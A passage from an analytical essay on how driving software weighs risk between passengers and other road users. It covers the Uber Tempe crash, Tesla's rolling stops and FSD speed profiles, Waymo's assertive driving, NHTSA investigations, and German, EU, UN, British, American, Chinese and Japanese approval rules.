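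Engineers can also put a filter after the network. RSS does not depend on how the rest of the driving software works, so a separate program could check the distance ahead and brake whenever the network leaves too little. This restores a rule that people can read, but someone must again choose its numbers. The filter also needs its own reliable measurements of distance and speed, or it will repeat the network's mistakes.

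Outsiders can inspect some of these choices more easily than others. A company can show an auditor its rewards, its filter and its reasons for deleting recordings. The network itself is harder to interpret, but testers can vary only whether the person ahead in a scene is on foot or in a car, and measure how much room the network leaves. Like Lepird's comparisons of collision avoidance designs, these tests could reveal the priorities implied by the network's behaviour. But the network may behave differently in untested scenes, and retraining can change the results.

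### Japan's proposal of October 2026

Japan raised this problem with the United Nations working group on automated driving, which met in Sydney from 6 to 9 October 2026. The group is considering what to add to the new international rules, including UN Regulation 185. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, Japan recognised in its paper that end-to-end systems can respond flexibly to traffic and cost less to introduce, because they rely less on detailed maps. Japan was concerned that people have limited insight into how the systems reach decisions, that the systems' behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the cause of a crash.

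Japan proposed that the group first identify the issues, then discuss them and consider whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and finally amend the rules if necessary. The plan does not yet include details of what a manufacturer would have to disclose.

Later that month, the Netherlands suggested to a related UN group on artificial intelligence that authorities instead check how a company manages its data, develops and tests its models, controls changes and monitors cars on the road. Such an audit could uncover who decided to delete the close passes, and why. The company would also not need a new approval each time it updated a model, even if retraining changed how much room a car leaves a cyclist.

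## What companies built in and what they let drivers select, 2016 to 2026

Companies rarely publish the weights and limits in their driving software, so outsiders mostly learn about them from interviews, recall notices and investigations of deaths. These sources give some idea of how Mercedes, Nuro, Uber, Tesla and Waymo built their priorities into fixed logic. Tesla also lets drivers choose a driving style from a menu that the company sets.

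### Mercedes and Nuro on who comes first

In October 2016 Christoph von Hugo, who managed driver assistance and active safety at Mercedes-Benz, told the magazine *Car and Driver* that a self-driving Mercedes should save the people inside it. He argued that nobody can know what happens to other people after a car is sacrificed to save them, so the car should save the people who can certainly be saved.

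Newspapers took this to mean that Mercedes would run over pedestrians to protect its customers. Its parent company, Daimler, then corrected the remark, saying that it had made no decision in favour of occupants, that neither programmers nor software had any right to weigh one life against another, and that German law did not permit such a choice.

Von Hugo's argument does not really support a rule that favours the people in the car. If certainty is what matters, a planner can use the probabilities directly, which will often mean protecting the pedestrian. Suppose a passenger with a seat belt and airbag has a 2% chance of dying if the car hits a barrier, and a pedestrian has a 30% chance of dying if it doesn't. Saving "the one in the car" then exposes the pedestrian to a 30% risk to spare the passenger a 2% one, much as a selfish setting on the ethical knob would.

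The episode shows only how one senior manager thought, because Mercedes had no car on sale that could make such a choice. Carmakers still had a commercial incentive to favour passengers, since people in Bonnefon and colleagues' surveys preferred to buy cars that protect their passengers.

Nuro, a Californian company, had an easier choice because its small delivery vehicles had no seats. In a 2018 safety report, it wrote that a vehicle with nobody inside could put the safety of other road users ahead of its contents. In 2020 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, exempted Nuro's R2, which had a top speed of 25 mph, from rules on mirrors and windscreens that made sense only for a vehicle with a driver.

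Few people would object to Nuro's priority, which matches the German commission's rule that people come before property. But it does not help the vehicle choose between two people outside, and it depends on the vehicle being empty. In 2025 Nuro agreed to supply its software for a robotaxi service with Uber and the carmaker Lucid. Once a vehicle carries a passenger, Nuro has to decide, as von Hugo did, how to weigh the passenger's safety against that of people outside.

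### The one-second wait in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018 a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software did in its final report of November 2019:

| Time before impact | What happened |
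| --- | --- |
| 5.6 s | The software detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | It switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", each time discarding her earlier positions |
| 1.2 s | It classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, and a one-second wait begins |
| 0.2 s | The wait ends; the software sounds an alert and starts to slow the car gradually |
| 0.02 s | The operator takes hold of the wheel |

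The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because Uber's design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It also lacked her earlier positions, so it could not tell that she was walking steadily into the car's lane.

Uber's engineers called the wait "action suppression". They worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for something harmless. The wait gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to act. The engineers also limited braking to 7 m/s². If that was not enough to avoid a collision, the software alerted the operator and slowed the car gently, rather than braking as hard as it could to soften the impact. Uber also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, to keep the two systems from interfering with each other.

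When the wait began, the car was travelling at about 43 mph (19.3 m/s) and was roughly 22 metres from Herzberg. Had it braked at 7 m/s² from that moment, it would have hit her at

$$v = \sqrt{19.3^2 - 2 \times 7 \times 22} \approx 8 \text{ m/s}$$

or about 18 mph. It actually hit her at 39 mph, with nearly five times the energy. Real brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the benefit would have been somewhat smaller. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash with its own emergency braking switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

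Uber's wait before braking was a value judgement by Loke's test, even though nobody at Uber thought a smooth ride was worth a pedestrian's life. A designer who worried more about people in the road would have accepted more false alarms. Uber relied on the operator to intervene, and she was looking at her phone. The designers of the aircraft system ACAS X made the same kind of trade-off when they penalised alerts, but they measured the effect on millions of simulated encounters.

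The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. Prosecutors did not charge the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She should have been watching the road, but the software gave her only a fifth of a second's warning. Like the pilots who had to correct MCAS, her job was to make up for a design she had not chosen. Herzberg had no part in the arrangement. Uber later removed the wait.

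### Rolling past the stop sign

In October 2020 Tesla began testing a function on some customers' cars that let them roll through stop signs. It was part of Full Self-Driving (FSD), which is a driver-assistance system despite its name. According to Tesla's recall report of January 2022, a car could continue without stopping only if the driver had enabled the function and the junction had stop signs on every side and speed limits of 30 mph or less. The car also had to be moving at under 5.6 mph in good visibility and have detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

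Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said there had been no safety problem because the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if the way was clear. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries. Many human drivers do the same, and stopping completely at an empty junction may annoy the driver behind.

This defence is weak because the cameras can fail to detect a pedestrian. A full stop gives that pedestrian some protection, which is lost if the car rolls on whenever its cameras detect nobody. The driver saved a second or two, while people crossing the road bore most of the risk. The law also required drivers to stop, and Tesla had in effect decided that its customers could ignore that duty at quiet junctions.

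After two meetings with NHTSA, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars and disabled the rolling-stop function with a software update. In practice, the regulator had removed an option that drivers could select. The behaviour could still return without anyone programming it, because a network that learns from recordings of human drivers will tend to learn their rolling stops unless engineers filter them out.

### Waymo's cars become less polite

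Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had a reputation for timid driving. In late 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that its cars had started to drive more like human taxi drivers. A senior product manager told the newspaper that Waymo wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive", which the company considered necessary for expanding on San Francisco's busy streets.

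Assertive driving can be good for traffic. Suppose a car has to turn across a stream of vehicles that arrive at random, at an average rate $\lambda$. If the driver wants a gap of at least $t$ seconds, the average wait is

$$W = \frac{e^{\lambda t} - 1}{\lambda} - t$$

If a vehicle passes every six seconds on average, a car that requires an eight-second gap before crossing waits about 8.8 seconds, while one that accepts a six-second gap waits 4.3. The shorter wait also benefits the drivers queuing behind, who may be less tempted to overtake. But drivers in the traffic being crossed have two seconds less to react if the car stalls halfway across.

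Waymo chose the new driving style for its whole fleet. Passengers get shorter trips and the company can serve more people, but passengers and other road users share any added risk. The size of that risk is unclear, because a more predictable car may also avoid some crashes.

NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo in late 2025 after its cars failed to slow or stop fully for school buses, and the NTSB opened its own several months later, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026). It would be wrong to blame the cars' assertive style without evidence, but a company that trains its cars to wait less has to make sure they still wait where the law requires it.

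### Five profiles, from Sloth to Mad Max

In October 2025 Tesla released version 14 of FSD with a new menu of "speed profiles". A profile determines how fast the car drives and how often it changes lanes to get ahead. The online owner's manual, Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, describes five:

| Profile | Speed | Lanes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sloth | Under the speed limit | Not described |
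| Chill | Not described | Slower lanes, few changes |
| Standard | Normal, matching the flow of traffic | Not described |
| Hurry | Faster | More frequent changes |
| Mad Max | Faster than Hurry | More frequent changes |

Tesla said on social media that Sloth changes lanes more conservatively than Chill, according to TeslaOracle's *Tesla FSD v14 comes with the laziest speed profile named 'Sloth'* (2025). Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode* reported that Tesla first used the name of its Mad Max profile for an earlier mode in 2018, before FSD was available.

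Only the description of Sloth mentions the speed limit. Under every profile, the car also considers posted limits, navigation data, the speed of other vehicles and historical data from other Teslas. The manual does not specify how much each of these counts or how far above the limit a profile may go. If the historical data include speeds, as seems likely, customers who drove fast on a road could affect how fast other people's cars later drive there.

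Before version 14 of Tesla's FSD, drivers could turn a scroll wheel on the steering wheel to choose exactly how far the car's maximum speed should be above or below the limit. The same wheel now switches between profiles. *Tesla's FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed*, a Larry's World technology column, complained that users could change the mode but not the maximum speed. The new menu also ties speed to lane changes, so no profile suits someone who wants to drive briskly and stay in lane.

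Sloth is now the default profile in Tesla's FSD. The fan site Tesla North reported the change in January 2026 and said it should help new owners, many of whom are alarmed when the car exceeds the speed limit soon after they turn FSD on. The site added that a slow default would not hurt Tesla with regulators. If a driver selects another profile, such as Mad Max, the car keeps it on later trips until the driver changes it.

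The driver can override any profile by braking, steering or pressing a button, and Tesla uses this to assign responsibility to the driver. Its manual states, "You are driving Model S at all times," and makes owners responsible for deciding whether the car should stop or continue at a junction. Tesla also warns them never to predict what the software will do there, because its behaviour may appear inconsistent.

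### What American investigators are asking

Within weeks of the release, some drivers reported on social media that cars in Mad Max mode were exceeding speed limits and rolling through stop signs. NHTSA asked Tesla for information. "The human behind the wheel is fully responsible for driving the vehicle," the agency said in a statement that Shepardson reported for Reuters. Tesla did not immediately answer Reuters' questions, but it reposted a message that praised how Mad Max weaves through traffic and recommended it to people running late.

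NHTSA had already opened a wider investigation on 7 October 2025. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the document that opened it, covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles, meaning every Tesla equipped with FSD. It counts 58 reports of traffic violations, among them 14 crashes with 23 injuries and no deaths. Most of the reports fall into two groups:

- Cars went through red lights. Six of these cases ended in crashes, four of which injured people. In at least some, the car had stopped properly at the light and then set off while it was still red. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, and Tesla has since taken action there.
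- Cars moved into lanes meant for oncoming traffic, sometimes with little warning or time for the driver to intervene.

These numbers don't measure how dangerous FSD is, because many of the reports are complaints that investigators had not yet confirmed, and the document does not give the distance the cars had driven with FSD switched on. It also does not link the violations to a particular profile.

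NHTSA accepts that the driver is fully responsible, but is asking whether some of FSD's actions "forestall the driver's supervision" because they are unexpected. A driver stopped at a red light may be watching the road and still need a second to react when the car pulls away. If FSD does forestall supervision in this way, the driver has an override but cannot use it in time, and it is hard to see why the driver should take all the blame.

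By December 2025 NHTSA had 62 complaints, up from 44. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), the agency asked Tesla how many miles its customers had driven with FSD engaged, how much warning drivers had received in each incident, and whether an attentive driver could have intervened in time. It set a deadline of 19 January 2026.

Tesla asked for more time because a keyword search of its records had returned many irrelevant results. In mid-January its staff still had 8,313 to read, at about 300 a day, according to NHTSA (2026). In March the agency extended the deadline for Tesla's account of its tests and software changes to 13 April (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01*, 2026). By early December 2026 neither this investigation nor the Mad Max inquiry appears to have led to a published finding or a recall.

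NHTSA opened a separate investigation in October 2024, after four collisions, into how FSD performs when its cameras can't see well. In March 2026 it raised the investigation to an "engineering analysis", a stage that typically precedes a recall, and expanded it to about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

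This investigation concerns Tesla's choice of sensors, which has never been a driver setting. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone, so a driver in fog can select the Sloth driving profile but not radar. According to NHTSA's file on the case, on 28 June 2024 Tesla started work on an update to the software that detects poor camera visibility. The day before, it had reported a fatal crash that had happened seven months earlier.

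### What the UN rules allow in Europe

UNECE, the United Nations body that writes vehicle rules for Europe and many other countries, covers driver assistance in *UN Regulation No 171* (2024). The regulation keeps the driver responsible in every case. Manufacturers must design the software to follow national traffic rules in any manoeuvre it starts itself, but when the driver starts one, the system only assists and nobody guarantees that the manoeuvre is legal.

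That distinction would matter for Mad Max. The duty to design for the traffic rules applies when the profile itself initiates a lane change. It is less clear whether the duty covers speeding, because the regulation defines a manoeuvre as a change of path that takes the vehicle at least partly out of its lane or direction of travel. Speeding in a straight line does not meet this definition. The regulation has separate terms for speed, including a "driver-set maximum speed". American Tesla drivers lost that kind of control when profiles replaced the exact speed offset.

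The regulation's wording also gives manufacturers some leeway. UNECE explains that "shall" introduces a requirement the system must always meet, while "shall be designed to" introduces one that an authority checks mainly by examining the design. The duty to follow traffic rules uses the second wording. The regulation states that full compliance may be impossible because the rules vary so much between countries. It relies on the driver's attention where the system falls short, though it also states that drivers will supervise less as a system gets better.

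It is unclear whether European drivers get the same five profiles. Tesla's manuals differ slightly, and the company notes in its manual that features vary by market. The Model 3 edition of *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* on Tesla's Chinese website describes the Sloth profile as driving "at or below" the speed limit rather than under it.

The Netherlands was the first EU country to approve Tesla's Full Self-Driving system, and seven others had followed by October 2026, according to a Reuters investigation reprinted in Claims Journal as *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026). Prior (2026) reported in late November that 12 of the 27 member states supported it, three short of what Tesla needed for approval across the EU. A vote could come on 15 December, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026). Tesla now calls the product Tesla Assisted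 Driving, which is a more accurate name. UN Regulation 171 discourages marketing terms that national authorities consider misleading.

Tesla told European regulators that the system saves lives, but its evidence is poor. It compared cars driven by its own professional drivers with cars driven by ordinary owners. Because the professionals had driven too few miles to compare crash rates, Tesla used substitutes such as hard braking, honking and how seldom drivers used their indicators. All seven traffic-safety researchers consulted by Reuters said the study provided no evidence that the system prevents fatal crashes, Claims Journal reported. A Belgian safety group also found that the system often misreads speed limits. If so, even a profile meant to stay below the limit may exceed it.

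### A taxi without a menu

A passenger in a robotaxi can choose the destination and perhaps the music, but not the driving style. Comparing it with a privately owned Tesla shows how much the menu changes:

| | Private Tesla with FSD | Robotaxi |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who designs the driving style | Tesla | The company |
| Who selects it for a trip | The driver, from five profiles | The company |
| Who can override it | The driver | No passenger, though some Tesla taxis carry a safety monitor |
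| Whom regulators question about speeding | Tesla, while holding the driver responsible | The company |

In October 2026 NHTSA began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's own robotaxis drive too fast in active school zones. The evaluation covers about 1,000 vehicles, and Claims Journal reported that the agency had not yet decided whether to open a full investigation. Some of the vehicles are Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, so Tesla can't attribute any speeding by them to a driver who selected the Hurry setting.

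Suppose the same company's software drives a private car and a driverless taxi past a school at 30 mph in a 20 mph zone. The person behind the wheel of the private car gets a ticket, but the taxi has no driver to ticket. The danger to a child crossing the road is the same, and most of the code may be too. The difference is that the private owner accepted a warning and could have braked. This is a good reason to give the owner some of the responsibility, but Tesla still made the choices built into the driving profile.

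### The case for letting drivers choose

There are still good reasons to offer a menu of driving styles. People already choose how fast they drive, and no single style suits a nervous beginner, a parent with a sleeping baby and a commuter who knows the road. A driver may also have information the software lacks, such as that a passenger gets carsick. If the only style were very cautious, impatient drivers could press the accelerator or switch the system off, and would lose any safety benefit it has. Nyholm's argument about the ethical knob applies here too, since it is easier to hold people responsible for a style they selected.

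When Sloth is the default, a driver using Mad Max must have selected it at some point, which is a more deliberate choice than keeping the default.

These arguments work best for settings that mainly affect the people in the car, such as how gently it accelerates. They are weaker for speed. Suppose Sloth drives at 65 mph on a motorway and Mad Max at 75. Over 60 miles, Mad Max saves the driver a little over seven minutes. It also increases the car's energy in a crash, and the distance it needs to brake, by a third:

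$$\left(\frac{75}{65}\right)^2 \approx 1.33$$

Only the driver gains the seven minutes, but everyone nearby shares the extra danger, and none of them can see which profile the car is in. Human drivers impose the same danger when they speed, but they do it one at a time. A manufacturer that offers a speeding profile under a joke name makes it available to millions of people at a touch.

Tesla could keep most of the benefits by making every profile obey the speed limit and letting the menu vary only comfort, following distance and lane changes. Drivers who wanted to go faster would have to press the accelerator themselves, so they would be choosing to speed each time. But a car driving at the limit can be a nuisance, and perhaps a hazard, where everyone else is going faster. A smaller reform would be to publish how far above the limit each profile can go, so that drivers would at least know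 what they were accepting responsibility for.

Tesla updates its cars over the air, so it can change what the Hurry profile does after a driver has selected it. The UN rules provide for an identification number for software relevant to a vehicle's approval, which an authority can use to tell that the version has changed. Drivers see only the same five profile names, so even those who have read the manual closely can't be sure that a profile will stay the same.

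## How approval law came to share the decision, 2021 to 2026

American regulators began questioning Tesla about its speed profiles when customers were already using them. At least outside the United States, a company usually needs approval before it can run cars with no driver. Since 2021 legislators have used that requirement to forbid some defaults. They have mostly let manufacturers decide how a car weighs competing considerations, but the manufacturer must persuade an authority that the resulting car is safe enough.

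### Germany's rule on unavoidable harm

In 2021 Germany's parliament passed a law to move driverless vehicles from trials into regular service, at first only in fixed operating areas. According to the Bundestag committee report, the Christian Democrats, Social Democrats and Free Democrats supported it, the AfD and the Left opposed it, and the Greens abstained. In its bill, the government described the law as an interim measure until the EU had common rules, and warned that waiting would endanger Germany's lead in the technology.

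The law added section 1e to the Road Traffic Act, with three instructions for the system that avoids accidents:

- It must aim to avoid harm, and to reduce any harm it can't avoid.
- If it has to damage one thing or another, it must consider how important each is, and human life comes first.
- If it has to endanger one life or another, it may not give anyone more or less weight because of personal characteristics.

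These instructions gave legal force to the points on which the Ethics Commission had agreed. The statute does not settle whether the car should save the greater number of people, the question that had divided the commission.

Under Section 1e, a car that can continue only by breaking a traffic rule must stop safely and propose a manoeuvre to a "technical supervisor", a person who monitors it remotely and can approve the manoeuvre or switch the car off. In Germany, the simulated car that Gerdes and Thornton left stranded behind an obstacle would therefore wait for a human to let it cross the line. The car can wait half a minute for that decision, but in an emergency it has to rely on its default because there is no time to ask the supervisor.

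### What the EU fixes and what it leaves to the maker

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles, such as driverless shuttles. Its second annex repeats the German ban on weighting by personal characteristics and adds a rule, absent from section 1e, that the vehicle may not prioritise protecting the people inside it over protecting those outside.

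A car that followed von Hugo's 2016 remark and saved its occupants first would break that rule, but a maker could still program a car to put its occupants second. An ethical knob would apparently be legal in the EU if its settings ranged only from impartial to altruist. Under another clause, the car's strategy for avoiding a crash or reducing its severity "should" take account of how vulnerable the people involved are, which is weaker than the "shall" in the other two clauses.

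Where no specific traffic rule applies, the annex normally limits acceleration and braking to 2.4 m/s² for a vehicle carrying standing or unbelted passengers, because they could fall. A car that cannot continue and has to stop should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s². Stopping from 50 km/h takes about 40 metres at the lower rate and 24 at the higher one. The lower limit protects passengers but increases the risk to anyone on the crossing ahead, which is presumably why the Commission allows harder braking in emergencies.

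But the manufacturer sets the most important numbers, the acceptance criteria, which are the levels of remaining risk at which the system counts as safe enough to approve. It must take account of accident data, the performance of carefully driven ordinary vehicles, and the state of the technology, but the Commission does not prescribe the levels. The manufacturer also chooses the operating conditions, including the weather, the time of day and the kinds of road, so it does not have to show how a shuttle approved only for dry daylight responds to pedestrians in the rain.

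The authority then checks that the car is free of "unreasonable risk", which the European Commission defines as a higher overall level of risk to occupants and other road users than with a human driver. Because the test is of overall risk, cars that cut total deaths but killed more pedestrians, the case Koopman and Widen warn about, could still pass. The rule against ranking people outside the car below its occupants would help, but it appears in the part of the annex on critical situations. The part on ordinary driving, where most of the small risks arise, requires safe speeds and appropriate distances without specifying whose safety comes first.

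The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) made a related complaint that the draft's tests mainly covered how the vehicle behaves towards other vehicles and included too little on pedestrians and cyclists, even though the rules covered city streets.

Passengers must have a way to request a stop, but the software chooses how and where to stop. The car must record when an emergency manoeuvre begins and which version of the software was running. The required data do not include the manoeuvres that the planner rejected or how it scored them, so an investigator could learn that the car swerved but not how the software compared swerving with the alternatives.

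### A parking rule shows another way to divide the work

EU law at first limited each type of driverless vehicle to 1,500 registrations a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepared for larger numbers, starting with cars that park themselves. It left the clauses on unavoidable harm and acceptance criteria unchanged, and added an annex for automated parking that divides the work differently.

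Under this annex, the authority sets the tests' pass/fail criteria. The manufacturer specifies the distance the car keeps from people and objects, its top speed (up to 30 km/h), and the "smallest relevant object", the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect and react to. Test staff then place that object in the car's path.

If a manufacturer specifies a figure 80 cm tall, the car could stop for it every time and still fail to detect a crawling toddler. The authority can order extra tests, and it could object because the annex also requires the car to avoid all collisions with road users who cross its path. But someone there first has to notice that the manufacturer chose the figure's height.

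### The UN texts rely on the maker's argument

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for two closely related texts. UN Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 treaty under which an authority approves a vehicle before sale and other member countries recognise the approval. Global Technical Regulation 26 belongs to a 1998 treaty whose members include the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

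Both texts centre on the safety case, a manufacturer's structured, evidence-based argument that its system is safe enough. According to the law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft global regulation, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the manufacturer must support this argument with simulation, track tests and road tests. It must also run a safety management system with regular independent audits, monitor its cars in service and report safety problems to the authorities. A Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained in March that the texts rely on these methods more than on strict tests with pass marks.

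The draft contained very little on unavoidable harm. When a collision cannot be avoided, the system must "aim to mitigate its severity", as Sidley quotes it. That phrase probably survived, because the last edits before the vote concerned numbering, fallback requirements and data recording, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026). The duty does not specify whose injuries count towards severity, so one maker's car could swerve to spare a cyclist, another's could brake to spare its passenger, and both makers could argue that they had complied.

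Regulation 185 also requires a level of safety at least equal to that of a competent and careful human driver, and manufacturers will have some freedom in applying this too. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a draft guidance document explains the rules without adding obligations. In GlobalAutoRegs' summary of one proposed passage, manufacturers would explain how they determine what a competent and careful driver would do, and no method would count as better than another. One company might simulate an alert driver who reacts in a set time, while another might list such a driver's behaviours.

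GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* describes a proposal to stop listing a collision as an example of a failure to meet the requirements, on the grounds that the automated car does not cause every collision and cannot avoid some. The change would be fair to manufacturers, but somebody would have to decide after each crash whether the harm was avoidable, and the manufacturer would usually have the best data and the strongest interest in the answer.

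The list of road users that a car must take care around is still under discussion. The organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals. The draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as pedestrian behaviour, but some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. The experts agreed to return to the question.

### When the rules take effect

The United Nations (2026) formally notified the member countries of Regulation 185 on 30 July. Under the treaty, the regulation takes effect six months after that notice unless more than a fifth of them object. An official told AFP that he expected the regulation to take effect in January 2027 (CTV News, *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*). UN News (2026) expected it sooner, about a month after the vote.

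The global regulation has no common starting date. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of it, and to give the forum its reasons in writing if it can't.

| Text | Position in early December 2026 | Next date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UN Regulation 185 | Awaiting the end of the objection period | 30 January 2027 |
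| Global Technical Regulation 26 | Agreed, for each country to adopt or decline | None in common |
| UN guidance document | Draft | Possible adoption in March 2027 |
| Amendments to both UN texts | Early proposals | Final drafts due by January 2029 |

GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives the date for the guidance, and a mandate summarised by GlobalAutoRegs gives the date for the amendments. Manufacturers may therefore have to prepare their first safety cases before the official guidance exists.

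The amendments could change whether the driver or the software has final control. In October 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC submitted proposals for cars that can hand control back to a driver, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The system would start a handover only if it determined that the person was available to drive. It would then reduce its own control gradually, and could take control back if the person was not driving safely. These safeguards would make sense for a passenger who has just woken up. They would also turn the driver's override into a request that the software can reject, which is closer to Airbus's philosophy than to Boeing's.

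Britain reported at the same meeting that some requirements in Regulation 185 had no provision for assessing them, and that some assessments matched no requirement. A manufacturer can easily claim to meet a requirement that the authority has no agreed way to check.

### Britain's ten draft principles

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the transport secretary authorise a car that can drive itself safely and legally. When deciding, the transport secretary must pay particular regard to a statement of safety principles. The Department for Transport published a draft of the statement on 17 June 2026 in its consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026).

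Some of the ten principles would affect defaults that American companies have already tried. Principle 1 covers traffic law, speed limits and the Highway Code, and would make a rolling stop hard to justify. Under Principle 10, data taken from human drivers should represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding.

These two principles could influence what a learned system does. The Highway Code advises drivers to leave cyclists at least 1.5 metres when overtaking at up to 30 mph. A network trained on a mixture of close and wide passes might learn to leave 1.15 metres, as in the earlier example. Under the draft, its engineers would have good reason to delete the close passes, and an official could compare the result with the Code's figure.

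Principle 6 is the most directly relevant to how a car distributes risk. Under it, cars should improve safety "for all", minimise risk to occupants and other road users, and avoid disproportionately increasing risk to any group. Unlike the EU's definition of unreasonable risk, this would cover a case in which total deaths fall but pedestrian deaths rise.

Companies can evidently produce figures for each group. *Automated vehicles* cites Waymo's research on 56.7 million miles of driverless travel in the United States, which found 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 82% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists than human drivers would have had.

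But principle 6 is much better at preventing losses than at sharing gains. Suppose human drivers in a region kill 60 vehicle occupants and 40 pedestrians a year, and two companies offer to replace them:

| | Occupants killed | Pedestrians killed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human drivers | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Company A | 12 | 30 | 42 |
| Company B | 18 | 22 | 40 |

Neither company increases the risk to any group. Company A's cars cut occupant deaths by 80% but pedestrian deaths by only 25%, and they kill slightly more people in total than Company B's. An official could object that A had not minimised risk, but would first have to know that B's balance between occupant and pedestrian safety was achievable.

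The department decided against including a numerical safety target, partly because early fleets will be too small to show whether they meet one. That is true at least for deaths. Britain has roughly one road death per 200 million vehicle miles. A company would need about 600 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse. A hundred cars, each covering 50,000 miles a year, would take 120 years to drive that far.

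The draft therefore describes behaviour instead, such as anticipating hazards and driving predictably. The Dutch approval authority is considering a similar approach for automated lane keeping. It defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Engineers can then compare the car with a real person. The definition helps less with unavoidable harm, because driving examiners don't test how a candidate would choose whom to hit.

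### Leaving explainability to other rules

Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence wanted cars to make decisions transparently. The department considered explainability and resistance to cyberattack, and concluded that both fit better in other parts of the regulatory framework.

There is a reasonable case for this. The principles are meant to help the minister judge how a car drives, and a car can drive well even if nobody can explain each movement of the steering wheel. A strict duty to explain might also exclude learned systems that turn out to be safer. The Act already provides for powers to demand safety data and for independent investigation of incidents.

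Still, principle 6 is hard to apply without some explanation. If a fleet hits more cyclists than expected, the cause could be a low weight on cyclists' safety, poor detection at dusk or routes with many cyclists, and each needs a different remedy. If explanations come only through investigations, officials will learn the cause only after people have been hurt. A narrower duty could avoid much of the difficulty. For example, the law could require a company to disclose how its design balances risk between groups, but not to explain every decision.

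### The United States, China and Japan

American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which by law must be specific and objective. A safety case is neither specific nor objective, and Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations. The SELF DRIVE Act, which Representative Bob Latta introduced in February 2026, would clarify and expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles. It is also meant to replace the current mix of state rules with a federal framework.

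NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance. It invited comments from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2027 and suggested fifteen chapters, which GlobalAutoRegs lists. Their topics include safety cases, compliance with the laws of different states, and "behavioral competencies". None is specifically about how a car should divide risk between its passengers and other people, although a chapter on behaviour could cover it.

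China published a mandatory national standard on 30 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new types of vehicle from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. China's representative had said in January that the national rules would build on the UN draft with more detailed provisions, GlobalAutoRegs reported. One of these provisions covers cars that rely on a person to take over when asked. If the person doesn't, the car must be able to change lanes as it brings itself to safety, so a Chinese maker can't build a car that always stops where it is.

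Japan has allowed driverless services since April 2023 if the prefecture's public safety commission permits them. It also helped lead the drafting of the UN texts, and its proposal on end-to-end systems could change them.

### Would a car that counts its passengers double pass?

The earlier emergency with a pedestrian and a wall helps to compare these rules. A planner that counted the two people equally swerved, while one that counted the passenger as two people braked.

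| Rules | Most relevant provision | Does the double weight pass? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| German statute | No weighting by personal characteristics | Probably, unless being a passenger counts as a personal characteristic |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | People outside may not rank below people inside | No in an emergency; unclear in ordinary driving |
| UN texts | Aim to reduce the severity of the collision | Possibly, with a strong safety case |
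| British draft | No disproportionate increase in risk to any group | Possibly, if pedestrians are safer than they are today |
| US federal rules | None on this point | Yes, though NHTSA could still investigate a defect |

A pedestrian who counts half would bear a 30% risk to spare the passenger a smaller one, solely because the passenger is in the car. An EU manufacturer might argue that the pedestrian has not been "subordinated", since the car still takes some account of them, but I find this hard to accept.

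Even a clear ban on double weights would be easy to get around, perhaps by accident. With the passenger's weight set to 1, braking scores 0.32 and swerving scores 0.25, and the car chooses the lower score, so it swerves. Adding a penalty of 0.10 for the discomfort of violent steering raises the score for swerving to 0.35, and the car brakes, as it did with the double weight. An inspector who searched the code for a bias towards passengers would find none. The planner by Geisslinger and colleagues avoids this by dropping its comfort penalties when no permitted path remains, and a regulator could require every planner to do the same.

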